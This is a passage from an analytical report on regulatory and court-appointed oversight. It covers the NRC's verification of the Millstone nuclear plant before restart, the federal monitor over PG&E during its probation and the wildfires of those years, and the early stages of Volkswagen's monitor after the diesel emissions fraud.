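Northeast, like Abbott, stopped production itself. It shut down Unit 1 on 4 November 1995 for a refueling planned to take 50 days. That autumn NRC investigators found that the company had been moving fuel out of the core sooner after shutdown than its safety analysis report assumed, when it was still giving off more heat. A safety analysis report describes how a plant is built and how it should behave in an accident, and the NRC holds the licensee to it. In February 1996 Northeast's own reviewers found numerous errors in Unit 1's report and warned that the other reactors might have similar problems.

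Northeast shut down Unit 2 on 20 February because debris could clog valves in a system that injects cooling water after a major leak. It shut down Unit 3 on 30 March because valves in a backup water supply did not meet NRC requirements. Soon afterwards it found that engineers had not properly allowed for temperature when they calculated the stresses on some emergency spray pipes. Both Unit 3 defects had existed since the unit began operating more than ten years earlier.

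Shirley Ann Jackson, the NRC's chairman, sent the first order to members of Congress on the day the agency issued it. The order, enclosed with her letters (Jackson, 1996), lists dozens of other departures from the licensed design. At Units 2 and 3, workers had installed instruments with the plastic shipping plugs still in them. At Unit 2, someone had extended a pipe to just outside the building without documenting the change. The pipe froze and disabled both trains (duplicate sets of equipment) of a cooling water system.

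The NRC suspected that some employees had known about problems and kept quiet. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) reports that the agency received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone, a sign that employees did not trust the company to deal with their concerns. Northeast's own reviewers had reported since 1991 that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns, but little had changed.

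In June 1996 the NRC put all three reactors in a watch-list category that required its commissioners to approve any restart. It later fined Northeast $2.1 million, which must have been small compared with the revenue lost while a reactor sold no electricity for two years.

### Checking the design by sample

NRC staff met with Northeast on 12 August 1996. Northeast sent written commitments the next day, and on 14 August the NRC turned them into a binding order. Northeast waived its right to a hearing. Anyone else the order harmed could request one, but a request would not suspend the order. A senior NRC official could relax or cancel the order if Northeast showed good cause.

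The process was quick without a judge, but it relied heavily on the NRC, which had just acknowledged signs of weakness in its own oversight of Millstone. Some outside scrutiny came from the Connecticut Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, a state body whose representatives observed the work, and from public meetings that the NRC held near the plant about every six weeks.

*Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3*, by the NRC's executive director, Callan (1998), gives the most detailed account of the work at Unit 3. Northeast first reviewed all 88 systems important to safety or risk. By July 1996 it had identified 1,187 discrepancies and decided to fix 597 of them before restart. It later estimated that the whole review took 700,000 person-hours.

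An engineering firm, Sargent & Lundy, then checked a sample. Northeast proposed the firm and paid it, but the NRC had to approve the firm, its plan and, after an interview, each specialist on the team. Nobody on the team could have a financial interest in Northeast or have worked on Unit 3's design. The firm also agreed not to seek other work from Northeast Utilities during the review or for a year afterwards. These rules were much stricter than the ones for Abbott's expert. Some local residents still objected that the firm might be biased because it earned much of its income from the nuclear industry. The NRC accepted that risk because it wanted people who knew how to do the work.

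Sargent & Lundy examined 15 of the 88 systems in depth. It checked calculations, drawings, maintenance and test procedures, and every modification since the reactor was licensed, and it walked through the plant to compare the equipment with the drawings. It made a narrower check of 22 systems that limit the effects of an accident, some of them among the 15, to see whether the equipment could do what the accident analyses assumed. It also reviewed about 300 past changes to procedures, drawings, settings and the like, to see whether Northeast's processes for making changes could let the plant depart from its license again.

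The NRC chose four of the 15 systems in June 1997, mainly because of their importance to risk. Members of the public picked the other 11 at a meeting on the evening of 17 July by choosing two of nine groups of systems at random. Northeast had told the NRC that same day that it had finished looking for problems in all 88 systems, so it could not have given those 11 special attention in advance.

The sample was mainly a test of Northeast's own review. If outsiders found little wrong in the 15 systems, the NRC had more reason to trust what Northeast said about the other 73. But if five of the 88 systems had contained a serious defect, a random sample of 15 would have missed all five about 38% of the time. Choosing some systems for their risk, and checking parts of 51 others connected to them, should have improved the odds of finding a defect. Callan acknowledged that similar discrepancies probably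 remained in the unsampled systems, but expected them to be minor.

### Findings and disputes

Any reviewer at Sargent & Lundy could start a discrepancy report, even for an arithmetic error. The NRC sorted discrepancies into four levels. For Unit 3, the table gives the final count of Level 3 findings and the count of Level 4 findings as of 21 May 1998. The Unit 2 figures are from December 1998.

| Level | Meaning | NRC's likely response | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
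|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system departs from its licensed design and could not do its job | Add more systems to the sample | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | One of two duplicate trains departs from the design and could not do its job | Look for the same problem in other systems | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The system departs from the design but could still do its job | Look further if the company's corrections fail or a pattern emerges | 22 | 75 |
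| 4 | Minor errors that leave the system within its design | Look further only if an uncorrected pattern casts doubt on the design | 580 | 521 |

Northeast had to correct any departure from the licensed design at Level 3 or above before restart, but could leave most Level 4 items until later.

The NRC introduced these levels after its inspector general, the state council and members of the public raised concerns. The public had also asked for fixed triggers, so that a given finding would automatically enlarge the sample. The NRC refused because it considered design reviews too complex for that. The refusal is understandable, because a laboratory test for bacteria gives a much clearer result than a review of pipe stresses. But without fixed triggers, the agency could always decide that the sample was large enough, and it never formally enlarged the sample at either reactor.

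Sargent & Lundy sent each report to the NRC and Northeast at the same time, with a copy to the state council, and posted it online two business days later. Northeast's replies were also posted online, whereas Abbott's audits remain unpublished. Except on administrative matters, NRC staff monitored all contact between the firm and Northeast, most of which had to be in writing. Callan described this arrangement as slow and inefficient, and the firm often had to write again to explain what it was asking for.

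Northeast had to answer every report that the firm considered valid. The firm then accepted the answer, asked for more information, or agreed that there was no new discrepancy. If the two sides could not agree, the NRC decided. By 21 May 1998 the firm had closed 934 reports. It had confirmed 595 of them, found that Northeast had already identified the problem in 98, and concluded that the other 241, about a quarter, were not discrepancies. The reviewers therefore don't seem to have been reluctant to report possible problems. However, the NRC had to tell the firm to reconsider the levels it had given some reports, and to reissue others that it had dismissed as editorial.

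Unit 2 had a different contractor, Parsons Power Group, which reviewed 11 of 63 systems in depth. As the table shows, Parsons found over three times as many Level 3 discrepancies as Sargent & Lundy did in a larger sample. Travers (1999), in *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2*, gave two main reasons. The design records of this older reactor were vaguer, and Parsons usually chose the stricter reading. About 20 of the findings were also in areas that Northeast had already flagged as troublesome and was still examining. That leaves about 55, so Northeast's review of Unit 2 may have been less thorough. Two disagreements over what the license required went to the NRC, which sided with Northeast both times.

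### What the NRC's own inspectors caught

The NRC also spent about 12,000 inspection hours on the verification at Unit 3, compared with the 160,000 hours reported by Sargent & Lundy. Its inspectors repeated some of the firm's work and examined a system outside the sample, the charging system, which pumps water into the reactor. They found that trapped air might get into the charging and safety injection pumps and disable them, which Northeast's review had missed. The company later showed that the air would not have disabled the pumps, but by then it had reviewed about 25 other systems for similar problems. It found 14 more conditions, 12 of which it had to resolve before restart.

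Other NRC inspectors found that Northeast had not checked whether it was following a whole chapter of administrative requirements in its license documents. They also asked Sargent & Lundy to look more closely at several areas, and the extra work found nothing new. The NRC's inspections appear to have produced 24 violations, compared with Sargent & Lundy's 18 Level 3 findings at the time. These counts are only roughly comparable because the inspectors chose different targets, but they make it hard to credit Sargent & Lundy alone with the result.

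Millstone is weak evidence that a hired contractor can replace a regulator's inspectors. The NRC could choose systems, question engineers, correct the firm's grading and examine what the firm had left out. An agency without nuclear engineers could have done little of this. But ordinary NRC inspections had missed two of Unit 3's defects for over a decade. The extra hours, the fixed method and the closed plant probably all helped, and we can't separate their effects.

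Checking a plant's design also doesn't show whether its staff can run it. In April 1998 a separate team of 14 NRC inspectors watched the staff at Unit 3 prepare for restart. They saw weak operator performance during the first heat-up and found two valves out of position. The design review might never have revealed these problems.

### Measuring whether employees could speak up

The NRC's October 1996 order gave Northeast 60 days to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. Northeast also had to propose, for NRC approval, an independent overseer with full access to the site. The overseer would report at least quarterly to Northeast and the NRC at the same time. If an employee brought a safety concern to the overseer, the overseer had to encourage the employee to tell Northeast or, failing that, the NRC. If the employee refused both, the overseer would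 pass the concern to the NRC.

Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included people who had worked on similar programs at other nuclear plants and a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal. In Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, the NRC's executive director describes how the firm measured progress. It listed 12 attributes of a strong safety culture and grouped them under four criteria that Northeast had written:

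1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, prioritize and resolve those concerns effectively.
3. A separate employee concerns program deals effectively with issues that employees cannot settle through their managers.
4. Managers find and fix parts of the organization where people do not feel free to speak.

Little Harbor graded each criterion and attribute on a five-step scale from red (significant weakness) through three shades of yellow to green (world class). It considered anything below the middle yellow unacceptable for restart. To reach its grades, it interviewed 239 workers from across the site in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998. It also read case files, sat in on meetings and investigated alleged retaliation. In April 1998 it judged Northeast acceptable on all four criteria.

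These grades depended much more on judgment than the engineering findings did. Another engineer could redo a pipe calculation, but the difference between one shade of yellow and the next was hard to define. The complaint figures were ambiguous too. Allegations to the NRC rose slightly, from 71 in 1996 to 74 in 1997, the most for any nuclear plant site that year, while concerns that employees took to Northeast more than doubled, from 96 to 199. The NRC interpreted the second increase as a sign of growing trust. That is plausible, since Northeast was urging people to come forward, but then neither a rise nor a fall in complaints would have been clear evidence against the company.

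In the summer of 1997, with Little Harbor already at work, Northeast disciplined people connected with its training department, which led to allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contract workers in a valve department, then reversed it after deciding it had been inappropriate. Little Harbor investigated both incidents, and Northeast set up a board to review serious disciplinary measures before managers imposed them. Little Harbor's investigations helped Northeast understand and correct its mistakes, though its oversight hadn't prevented them.

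The NRC also checked Little Harbor's work. Its evaluators found Little Harbor's conclusions accurate, but considered its first quarterly report too thin and noted that it had not been formally tracking Northeast's responses to its recommendations. By April 1998, Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. It had accepted Northeast's responses to 67 of them, though it wanted to keep monitoring 24 of those, and it was still evaluating 40 other responses. Northeast had not yet answered the remaining four. So Little Harbor based its approval of restart on an improving trend, while many of its recommendations were still unresolved.

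### Restart and the years after

The commissioners still had some doubts. In May 1998 they asked their staff to assess a Northeast document, *Focus 98*, in which managers had used the phrase "isolate cynics". But they accepted that the working environment could support a restart and, according to the NRC (1999), required Little Harbor to continue its oversight. On 15 June they authorized Unit 3 to restart once staff had verified the remaining items. Callan gave the final approval on 29 June, and the reactor started up the next day after a 27-month shutdown.

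Unit 2 stayed out of service for more than three years. Travers presented the staff's case on its restart to the commissioners in April 1999. Unit 1 never restarted because Northeast decided it was no longer economic. The company told the NRC in July 1998 that the closure was permanent, so nobody had to verify the unit's design.

The October order was to last until Northeast's performance satisfied the NRC. Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, supported lifting it because Northeast had sustained a good environment for seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor. The commissioners agreed in March 1999, although Little Harbor was to continue making quarterly assessments. Seven months was a short test for a problem that Northeast's own reviewers had been describing since 1991. Northeast had also expanded its employee concerns staff from three or four people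 to about 25, and Little Harbor had called the resources devoted to the working environment extraordinary, so a company may not keep spending at that level once its regulator lifts the order.

Dominion, which took over Millstone, later settled another dispute with the NRC over the plant's design, this one about apparent violations involving pumps and changes the company had made to the plant. World Nuclear News' *Dominion institutes corrective actions at Millstone* reports that a new order required the company to examine a sample of changes it had made since 2002 without prior NRC approval. According to The Day's *NRC reaches settlement with Dominion over apparent violations at Millstone*, a state official was pleased that independent outside experts would take part. The settlement doesn't mean that the earlier repairs failed, but plants keep changing after outside engineers leave, and the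 verification of the 1990s covered Millstone only as it stood when they finished.

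## PG&amp;E: a court monitor over a utility that could not be shut down

Millstone's reactors stayed shut until outsiders had checked the repairs, but Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) could not be shut down because it supplies electricity to about 16 million people in northern California. After a jury convicted the company of six felonies in 2016, a federal judge put it on probation for five years with a monitor. PG&E kept operating, and during those years its equipment started fires that killed more than 100 people.

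### San Bruno and the original mandate

On 9 September 2010 a large PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and burned for hours while employees tried to shut off the gas. Eight people died, 58 were injured, and more than 100 homes burned. In August 2016 a jury found PG&E guilty of five counts of knowingly violating pipeline safety standards and one of obstructing the investigation. Judge Thelton Henderson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California imposed the heaviest fine and the longest probation the law allowed and required a monitor, according to the court's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020) by Judge William Alsup, who later took over the case. KQED reported that Henderson appointed Mark Filip, a former federal judge and deputy attorney general, as monitor in 2017.

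The original mandate covered 15 technical requirements for the gas business, PG&E's compliance and ethics program, and its general efforts to become safer, according to Filip's final report, which Alsup attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021). For example, PG&E had to test the strength of at least 500 miles of gas pipeline in 2017 and 2018. Filip's team attended several of the tests and confirmed that PG&E had tested 540 miles. PG&E also had to end its practice of periodically raising the pressure in its pipes to preserve a higher permitted maximum, and the team checked pressure data to make sure that it had.

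In 2018 PG&E re-inspected about 47,600 suspected gas leaks because staff might have cancelled the original reports without good reason. It then took so long to set up a desk to review cancellations that it had to re-inspect another 8,000. Filip still judged the improvement in gas safety substantial, and no gas pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. He acknowledged that some of the reforms began before he arrived, so the monitorship does not account for all of the improvement.

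### How the mandate grew

In October 2017, nine months into PG&E's probation, dozens of fires spread through northern California's wine country. The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, found that PG&E had ignited 17 of the 21 major ones. Those 17 fires killed 22 people and destroyed 3,256 structures. Most power lines have no insulation, so a falling branch can push two wires together and drop sparks onto dry grass. California law requires utilities to keep trees a minimum distance from their lines and to remove hazardous trees, and CAL FIRE attributed at least three of the fires to violations of that law.

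Afterwards the court, prosecutors, PG&E and Filip agreed that he would also examine the company's distribution lines, the lower lines that usually run between wooden poles. Filip said his mandate was expanded in late 2018 and early 2019, more than a year after the fires.

By then PG&E had caused a much worse disaster. On 8 November 2018 a worn steel hook broke on a high-voltage transmission tower and dropped a live cable. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise. Alsup counted 85 deaths, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to causing 84.

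Alsup held a series of hearings in early 2019 and visited the ruins with PG&E's directors and officers. In April he added five conditions to the company's probation:

1. PG&E had to comply fully with all laws on clearing trees and other vegetation.
2. It had to meet the targets in the wildfire plan it had submitted to state regulators.
3. Filip had to inspect tree work and equipment without notice, and question employees and contractors in the field.
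4. PG&E had to keep accurate records of its tree work and report to Filip every month.
5. It had to devote enough money and staff to this work, and could pay no dividends until it complied with the tree laws.

Widening the monitor's mandate was legally simple because Alsup was already supervising the sentence and needed no new lawsuit or conviction. A monitor's mandate under a settlement would be harder to extend unless the company had agreed in advance to let the government extend it.

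### What the field inspections found

Filip's inspectors started fieldwork in May 2019, according to the monitor's report to the court, *Monitor's Report on PGE Vegetation Management* (Filip, 2019). They looked mainly at places where PG&E's contractors had just finished "enhanced" tree work, which went beyond the legal minimum. Courthouse News reported that along 71 miles of line, they found 3,280 potentially risky trees that the contractors appeared to have missed. One tree had burn marks from touching a live wire, although contractors had recorded the work on it as complete five months earlier. According to a later Courthouse News story, PG&E told the court that the findings matched its own internal review, and it changed its procedures so that a second crew would remove hazards the first had missed.

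PG&E's tree work improved quickly, then seemed to worsen. Filip (2020) updated Alsup on the work in October 2020 in *Information Request Regarding Monitor Team Field Inspections*. Courthouse News gives his figures as 11.4 missed hazards per mile from May to July 2019, 1.1 from September to December, and 4.82 in 2020. NBC Bay Area reports that about half of the trees missed in 2020 posed a serious risk.

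The totals in Filip's final report suggest a different interpretation of 2020. The last two columns below follow from his counts.

| Enhanced tree work | Miles inspected | Trees checked | Problems missed | Missed per mile | Missed per 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2019 | 324 | 25,165 | 355 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 42 | 11,280 | 149 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 2021, to November | 200 | 32,269 | 154 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

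Misses per mile tripled between fall 2019 and 2020, but misses per tree hardly changed. In 2020 the inspectors visited places with over three times as many trees per mile. So the contractors were probably no more careless than before, although each mile of line was more dangerous. By 2021 their work had improved on both measures.

Even then, a miss rate of 1.5% was too high for the size of the job. Filip estimated that PG&E had missed about 60,000 trees in 2021 across the areas the state classified as high fire risk, and he doubted that a maker of car brakes would accept such a rate.

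He was also concerned about where PG&E worked. The company completed enough miles of enhanced tree work to satisfy the state, but in 2019 only 18.6% of that work was in the riskiest tenth of the high-risk area, according to its own models, and in 2020 the share fell to 6.3%. After Filip told the court this in October 2020, a new committee under the company's chief risk officer began choosing projects by risk, and in 2021 the share rose above 80%. This is probably the clearest improvement that followed from the monitor's work on wildfires, but it came 18 months after Alsup ordered the inspections, and after two fire seasons.

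The results for equipment were worse. Filip's team found faults that PG&E's inspectors had missed on 12% of the poles and similar structures it checked in 2019, 48% of a sample of 94 in 2020, and 27% in 2021. For transmission towers, the team reviewed the same aerial photographs as PG&E's inspectors and found missed problems on 83% of the steel towers in 2020 and 47% in 2021. Most of these problems were record-keeping errors, unclear photographs or faults that were not urgent, so the tower percentages overstate the danger.

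PG&E did not always repair the faults it found. By mid-2021 it had over 500,000 outstanding repair orders, which it estimated would cost more than $3 billion to clear. In August 2019, an inspector flagged a decayed wooden crossarm for repair within six months. PG&E never repaired it, and in June 2021 the crossarm broke and started a small fire.

### Turning findings into conditions

Alsup, who called PG&E's inspection reports "a mere courtroom prop", used these inspections to write new rules. His April 2020 order described how contractors climbed towers on the Camp Fire line just before the fire and reported no worn hooks. Inspectors later found 32 that needed immediate replacement. PG&E's form had only a yes-or-no question on whether such hardware was "in poor condition", so inspectors could not record partial wear. In 2019 inspectors checked another tower three times, by climbing it, by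 drone and with binoculars, and missed a cable that later broke loose and, on the evidence Alsup had seen, started the Kincade Fire.

The order required PG&E to hire its own inspectors to check the contractors' tree work. PG&E also had to record the age of every part on every transmission tower and film every tower inspection. The inspection forms had to show whether an inspector had touched or tugged the equipment. Alsup said he would be flexible if PG&E, Filip and the state regulator agreed on another way to achieve the same goals.

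The version Alsup adopted in August 2020 required less in places. PG&E had to record ages only for critical parts in high-risk areas, and to make conservative assumptions where it had no records. It also had to hire about 30 tree inspectors by the end of January 2021, and a separate crew to watch the tower inspectors at work. PG&E met the hiring target and then exceeded it. But it had about 5,000 contract tree-trimmers in the field, so 30 inspectors could have seen only a small part of their work. Alsup later regretted not requiring more.

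### A guilty plea and a judge's verdict

In June 2020, with 19 months of probation left, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn't prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020). A person who did this while on probation could expect prison, but PG&E agreed to pay a $3.5 million fine and $500,000 for the investigation's cost, separate from a $13.5 billion fund for fire victims.

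In September 2020 a tree fell on a live distribution line and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In July 2021 another tree hit a line and started the Dixie Fire, the second largest in California's history.

On 19 January 2022, six days before probation ended, Alsup wrote in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022): "I must acknowledge failure." By his count, PG&E had set at least 31 wildfires while on probation, burning nearly 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killing 113 people. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* puts the deaths at 111 and reports that the company still faced criminal charges over the Kincade and Zogg fires.

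Alsup blamed PG&E in particular for outsourcing its tree work, which it did partly to save money and partly, he believed, so that it could blame contractors in court. He also blamed its preference for keeping power flowing when it did not know whether a line was safe. He estimated that clearing the backlog of dangerous trees would take at least another seven years, and suggested splitting the company so that a separate utility served the high-risk areas.

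Two months earlier, in its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), PG&E had said that it had spent about $12 billion on wildfire safety in five years. It also said that climate change had transformed the danger, with high-risk areas growing from about 15% of its territory in 2012 to more than half. It objected to "threatening to criminalize" honest mistakes. Alsup accepted that drought and warming had made the fires worse, but thought this was a reason to clear trees faster.

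The company's best evidence came from a change it made two weeks after the Dixie Fire began, when it adjusted equipment on many high-risk lines to cut the power faster after detecting a disturbance. PG&E reported that ignitions on those lines then fell by about 80% compared with the average of the previous three years. Filip reported a 46% drop across all high-risk areas, including lines without the new settings. Both figures cover only a few months, but the year was very dry and ignitions had been running well above 2020's level. The new settings also meant more frequent and longer outages for customers. PG&E stressed that nobody had ordered the change, while Alsup asked why the company had waited for a catastrophe to make it.

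### Why the court had so little leverage

PG&E breached its probation almost continuously. Alsup had ordered full compliance with the tree laws, and a year later he thought the company was still years away from it. PG&E told him it was "unable to certify perfect compliance". A similar breach by Abbott could have kept its plant closed, although even FDA had to weigh the formula shortage. Alsup could not close PG&E, so he mostly responded to breaches by adding conditions.

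Fines were a poor substitute for a shutdown. Customers, including some who had lost their homes, would pay any fine that PG&E could recover through its rates, and any other fine would draw on the same cash as tree work and repairs. The ban on dividends was better designed because it penalized only shareholders. But with full compliance close to a decade away, a little more effort in one year would not bring the next dividend much closer, so the ban probably gave managers only a weak reason to hurry.

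The one kind of shutdown a court could credibly order was switching off particular lines for a day or two during dangerous winds. After the 2017 fires, Alsup proposed that PG&E do this wherever it had not cleared the trees. The company opposed the idea, partly because its customers depended on electricity, and Alsup reluctantly urged the shutoffs instead of ordering them. PG&E then adopted them voluntarily. During eight shutoffs in 2019, its crews found 365 fallen trees and limbs on distribution lines, and PG&E estimated that 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. No fire from those lines killed anyone or destroyed a home that season.

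Then customers complained about the outages. According to Alsup, PG&E loosened its criteria so that more lines stayed on in high winds, and the Zogg Fire started on one of them. PG&E says it used better forecasting to make shutoffs smaller and shorter while still greatly reducing the risk. Alsup had never made the shutoffs a condition of probation, so the company could change the criteria without asking him.

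The Dixie Fire shows that PG&E still strongly preferred to keep power on after four and a half years of supervision. At dawn on 13 July 2021, PG&E learned that a dam and a road tunnel had lost power. Its worker took more than five hours to reach the dam and over four more to reach the fault, where a fallen tree was leaning on a live wire and slowly heating up. The only other customer on the line was a railroad whose signals had battery backup, so PG&E could have turned the line off that morning without inconveniencing anybody.

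### Was the monitor looking at the wrong hazard?

Filip wrote that when his work began, "it is likely that nobody anticipated" the scale of the danger from PG&E's power lines. That partly defends the original mandate, since the conviction concerned a gas pipeline and the monitorship largely did what Henderson asked of it on gas. But Filip's appendix lists the Butte Fire of September 2015, which CAL FIRE attributed to PG&E. The fire killed two people and destroyed 877 structures more than a year before Henderson set the mandate. A mandate based on how PG&E was most likely to kill people next, rather than on preventing another San Bruno, might have included the power lines from the start.

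Later changes to the mandate also tended to respond to the most recent disaster. The wine country fires led the parties to focus on trees and distribution lines, and then a transmission tower started the Camp Fire. Most of the April 2019 conditions still concerned trees, and Alsup's detailed rules for towers came only after the Kincade Fire. Alsup thought the main failure in the Dixie Fire was PG&E's slow response to a fault, which none of the conditions directly addressed.

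The timing of the deaths supports the view that the mandate was aimed at the wrong hazard. Filip's appendix names 111 people who died in fires during probation, of whom 106 died before Alsup ordered the wildfire inspections in April 2019 and five died afterwards. The drop could easily be luck, since a different wind might have carried the Dixie Fire into a town. The area burned increased after the order, because the Dixie Fire alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of the acreage in Alsup's total.

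A better mandate in 2017 would probably have exposed the missed trees and badly planned work two years earlier. It is much less certain that it would have saved Paradise, because inspectors had climbed towers on that same line and seen nothing wrong. It also wouldn't have cleared decades of overgrown trees within five years. Filip found the problems once he had the authority to look for them, and he reported them bluntly. But he had no power to make PG&E spend more or work faster, and the judge he reported to could realistically impose few penalties.

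Part of the problem was the state's targets, which had become terms of PG&E's probation. Filip found that PG&E had largely met the numerical targets in its wildfire plan while its equipment kept causing deadly fires. A monitor who checked only compliance would have rated PG&E fairly well. Some of the targets had even fallen. PG&E had expected to do at least 2,450 miles of enhanced tree work a year, but state regulators approved 1,800 for 2020 and 2021, out of 25,500 high-risk miles.

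Expanding the mandate also had a drawback, because PG&E moved several of the managers who had improved gas safety to wildfire work, and Filip warned that the gas business could slip back. The company had five chief executives and at least 45 different directors during his term, so he often had to persuade people who had just arrived.

### When probation ran out

A five-year limit makes sense for most offenders, but PG&E needed longer to clear its trees, and it knew from the first day when the supervision would end. Alsup wrote in 2020 that he could not extend it. He later learned that the law was less clear. KQED's *Frustrated With PG&E Denial of Wildfire Charges, Judge Raises Possibility* reports that prosecutors told him in 2019 it appeared to be "an open question" whether a court could impose a new term running past five years. PG&E's lawyers argued that it could not. Alsup said he would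 seriously consider a request from prosecutors, but they never made one, and he declined to act without one.

PG&E's probation ended on 25 January 2022. Six days later, a state agency gave the company a safety certificate because it had met the statutory requirements, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022).

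The state had also arranged for a new monitor. The California Public Utilities Commission's *ISM Status Update Report Q1 2024* (2024) traces the role of this Independent Safety Monitor to PG&E's bankruptcy reorganization plan, one of the commission's own decisions, and Filip's final findings. Two years after Filip left, the new monitor was still reporting on gas safety and other matters. It works with the regulator that sets PG&E's rates and approves its wildfire targets, so its findings could in principle affect both. The arrangement is risky because the same regulator approved the falling targets that Filip criticized.

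Counties damaged by the Dixie Fire obtained a separate monitor through a civil judgment. The monitor's first *Annual Compliance Report*, by the monitoring firm FEP, gives the term as five years plus any "Cure Periods" that extend beyond them. Unlike PG&E's probation, this monitorship therefore has no fixed end date.

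## Volkswagen: one monitor, two mandates

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could distinguish an emissions test from ordinary driving. The pollution controls worked as they should during a test, but on the road the software disabled some of them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. According to the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, which Volkswagen accepted as true, supervisors in the engine department had realized that they could not design a diesel engine that both met new American limits and attracted enough buyers. About 585,000 cars had the software. In 2015, as Volkswagen prepared to admit the scheme to regulators, an in-house lawyer recommended that engineers check what documents they had. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its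 subsidiary Audi then deleted thousands of files.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, on top of about $11 billion it had already promised to car owners and a fund to offset the pollution. An Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2020) put the company's total fines and settlements at more than $33 billion. A federal court in Detroit also sentenced Volkswagen to three years' probation.

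PG&E's monitor could send people out to look for missed trees, but nobody can see cheating software by looking at a car, and the people responsible at Volkswagen had taken care to hide it. Volkswagen's monitor mainly had to judge whether the company's rules, staff and controls would catch another fraud.

### Two jobs for Larry Thompson

The government chose Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, who started in June 2017. He was both the monitor under the plea agreement and the "independent compliance auditor" under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017) and a parallel decree with California. Two earlier decrees had dealt with the cars already on the road, and the third set the civil penalty and the measures to prevent further violations.

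| | Monitor | Compliance auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Criminal plea agreement | Civil consent decrees |
| Task | Judge whether the compliance program can prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations | Check whether Volkswagen has done the specific things the decrees require |
| Companies covered | Volkswagen AG and its subsidiaries and affiliates, except Porsche | Volkswagen AG, Audi and two American subsidiaries |
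| Reports | Confidential | Public, in English and German, without business secrets |
| If Volkswagen withholds information | Prosecutors decide whether to press for it | Daily penalties can start after 30 days, and Volkswagen can go to court |
| Final product | A certificate about the program | A third annual audit report |

The decree lists much more concrete duties than the plea agreement. Volkswagen had to move the people who test cars for government approval out of the departments that develop the cars, so that engineers would no longer check their own work. It had to run a whistleblower system, treat violations of American environmental law as serious offenses, and add a question about integrity to its annual employee survey. Another outside firm had to audit its environmental management every year.

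Having the same person do both jobs avoided a second set of interviews and document requests. But it also meant that Thompson, who wrote the public audits, knew a good deal that he could not publish. Readers of those audits could learn whether Volkswagen had set up its new testing group on time, but not what Thompson thought of the managers who ran it.

The two roles also differed in who could enforce them. Prosecutors and Volkswagen agreed to make running a compliance program a condition of probation, but not hiring a monitor. If Volkswagen obstructed Thompson as monitor, prosecutors alone could decide whether it had breached the agreement. The judge in Detroit therefore had much less control over the monitor than Judge Alsup had over PG&E's. The Justice Department's 2023 rules for environmental prosecutors now require the opposite arrangement.

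### The exclusion of Porsche

Neither of Thompson's mandates covered Porsche, although Volkswagen owned it and the government had named it in the civil complaint. Diesel Porsche Cayennes from model years 2013 to 2016 also had the cheating software. Audi had developed their engines, which may be why prosecutors left Porsche out. But the plea agreement protected Volkswagen's subsidiaries from further charges over those cars' emissions, so Porsche got that protection without having to accept a monitor.

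The civil decree placed duties on Porsche much like those on the rest of the group, but no compliance auditor reviewed Porsche's work. Instead, the company's own head of internal audit reported to the Justice Department twice a year. The decree also treated Porsche's duties as complete on 30 June 2020, provided the company had kept roughly to the timetable in its own reform plan.

This is a weak arrangement for a group whose brands share engines. Thompson could examine how Audi designed an engine, but he had no right to examine how Porsche had adapted and tested it. The decree did make Volkswagen jointly liable for Porsche's duties, which gave the parent company some reason to oversee Porsche.

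### How the monitorship worked, step by step

Choosing the monitor took longer than planned. Volkswagen proposed three candidates, and prosecutors aimed to pick one within 60 days of the signing in January. They had announced Thompson by the sentencing on 21 April, and he took up the post in June. The agreement required the monitor's team to know anti-fraud and environmental law, compliance programs, and the car industry or a similar one.

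Thompson relied on outside firms for much of this expertise. Beveridge & Diamond, the law firm that supplied his deputy for emissions and environmental matters, contributed over 20 lawyers and staff over three years, not all of them full-time, according to its announcement *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete*. The whole team was larger, but it still had a lot to cover, since one supervisor in charge of development for the Volkswagen brand had about 10,000 people under him.

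The monitor had 60 days to write a work plan describing what he would do and which documents he wanted. Volkswagen and the prosecutors could comment on the plan, and the prosecutors settled any dispute. Volkswagen therefore knew in advance most of what he would examine. Unannounced visits matter less for checking a compliance program than for checking a tree-trimming crew, but an engineer with something to hide would still have had weeks to prepare.

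Thompson had to begin his review within 120 days of being hired. The agreement gave him access to documents, facilities and employees within his mandate, but Volkswagen promised only its best efforts to make former employees and suppliers available. He was to focus on the areas of greatest risk, and could use Volkswagen's internal audits if he trusted their quality. Prosecutors did not want him to investigate the diesel fraud again. He was to learn about it mainly from documents Volkswagen gave him, so he relied heavily on the company to understand how its old controls had failed.

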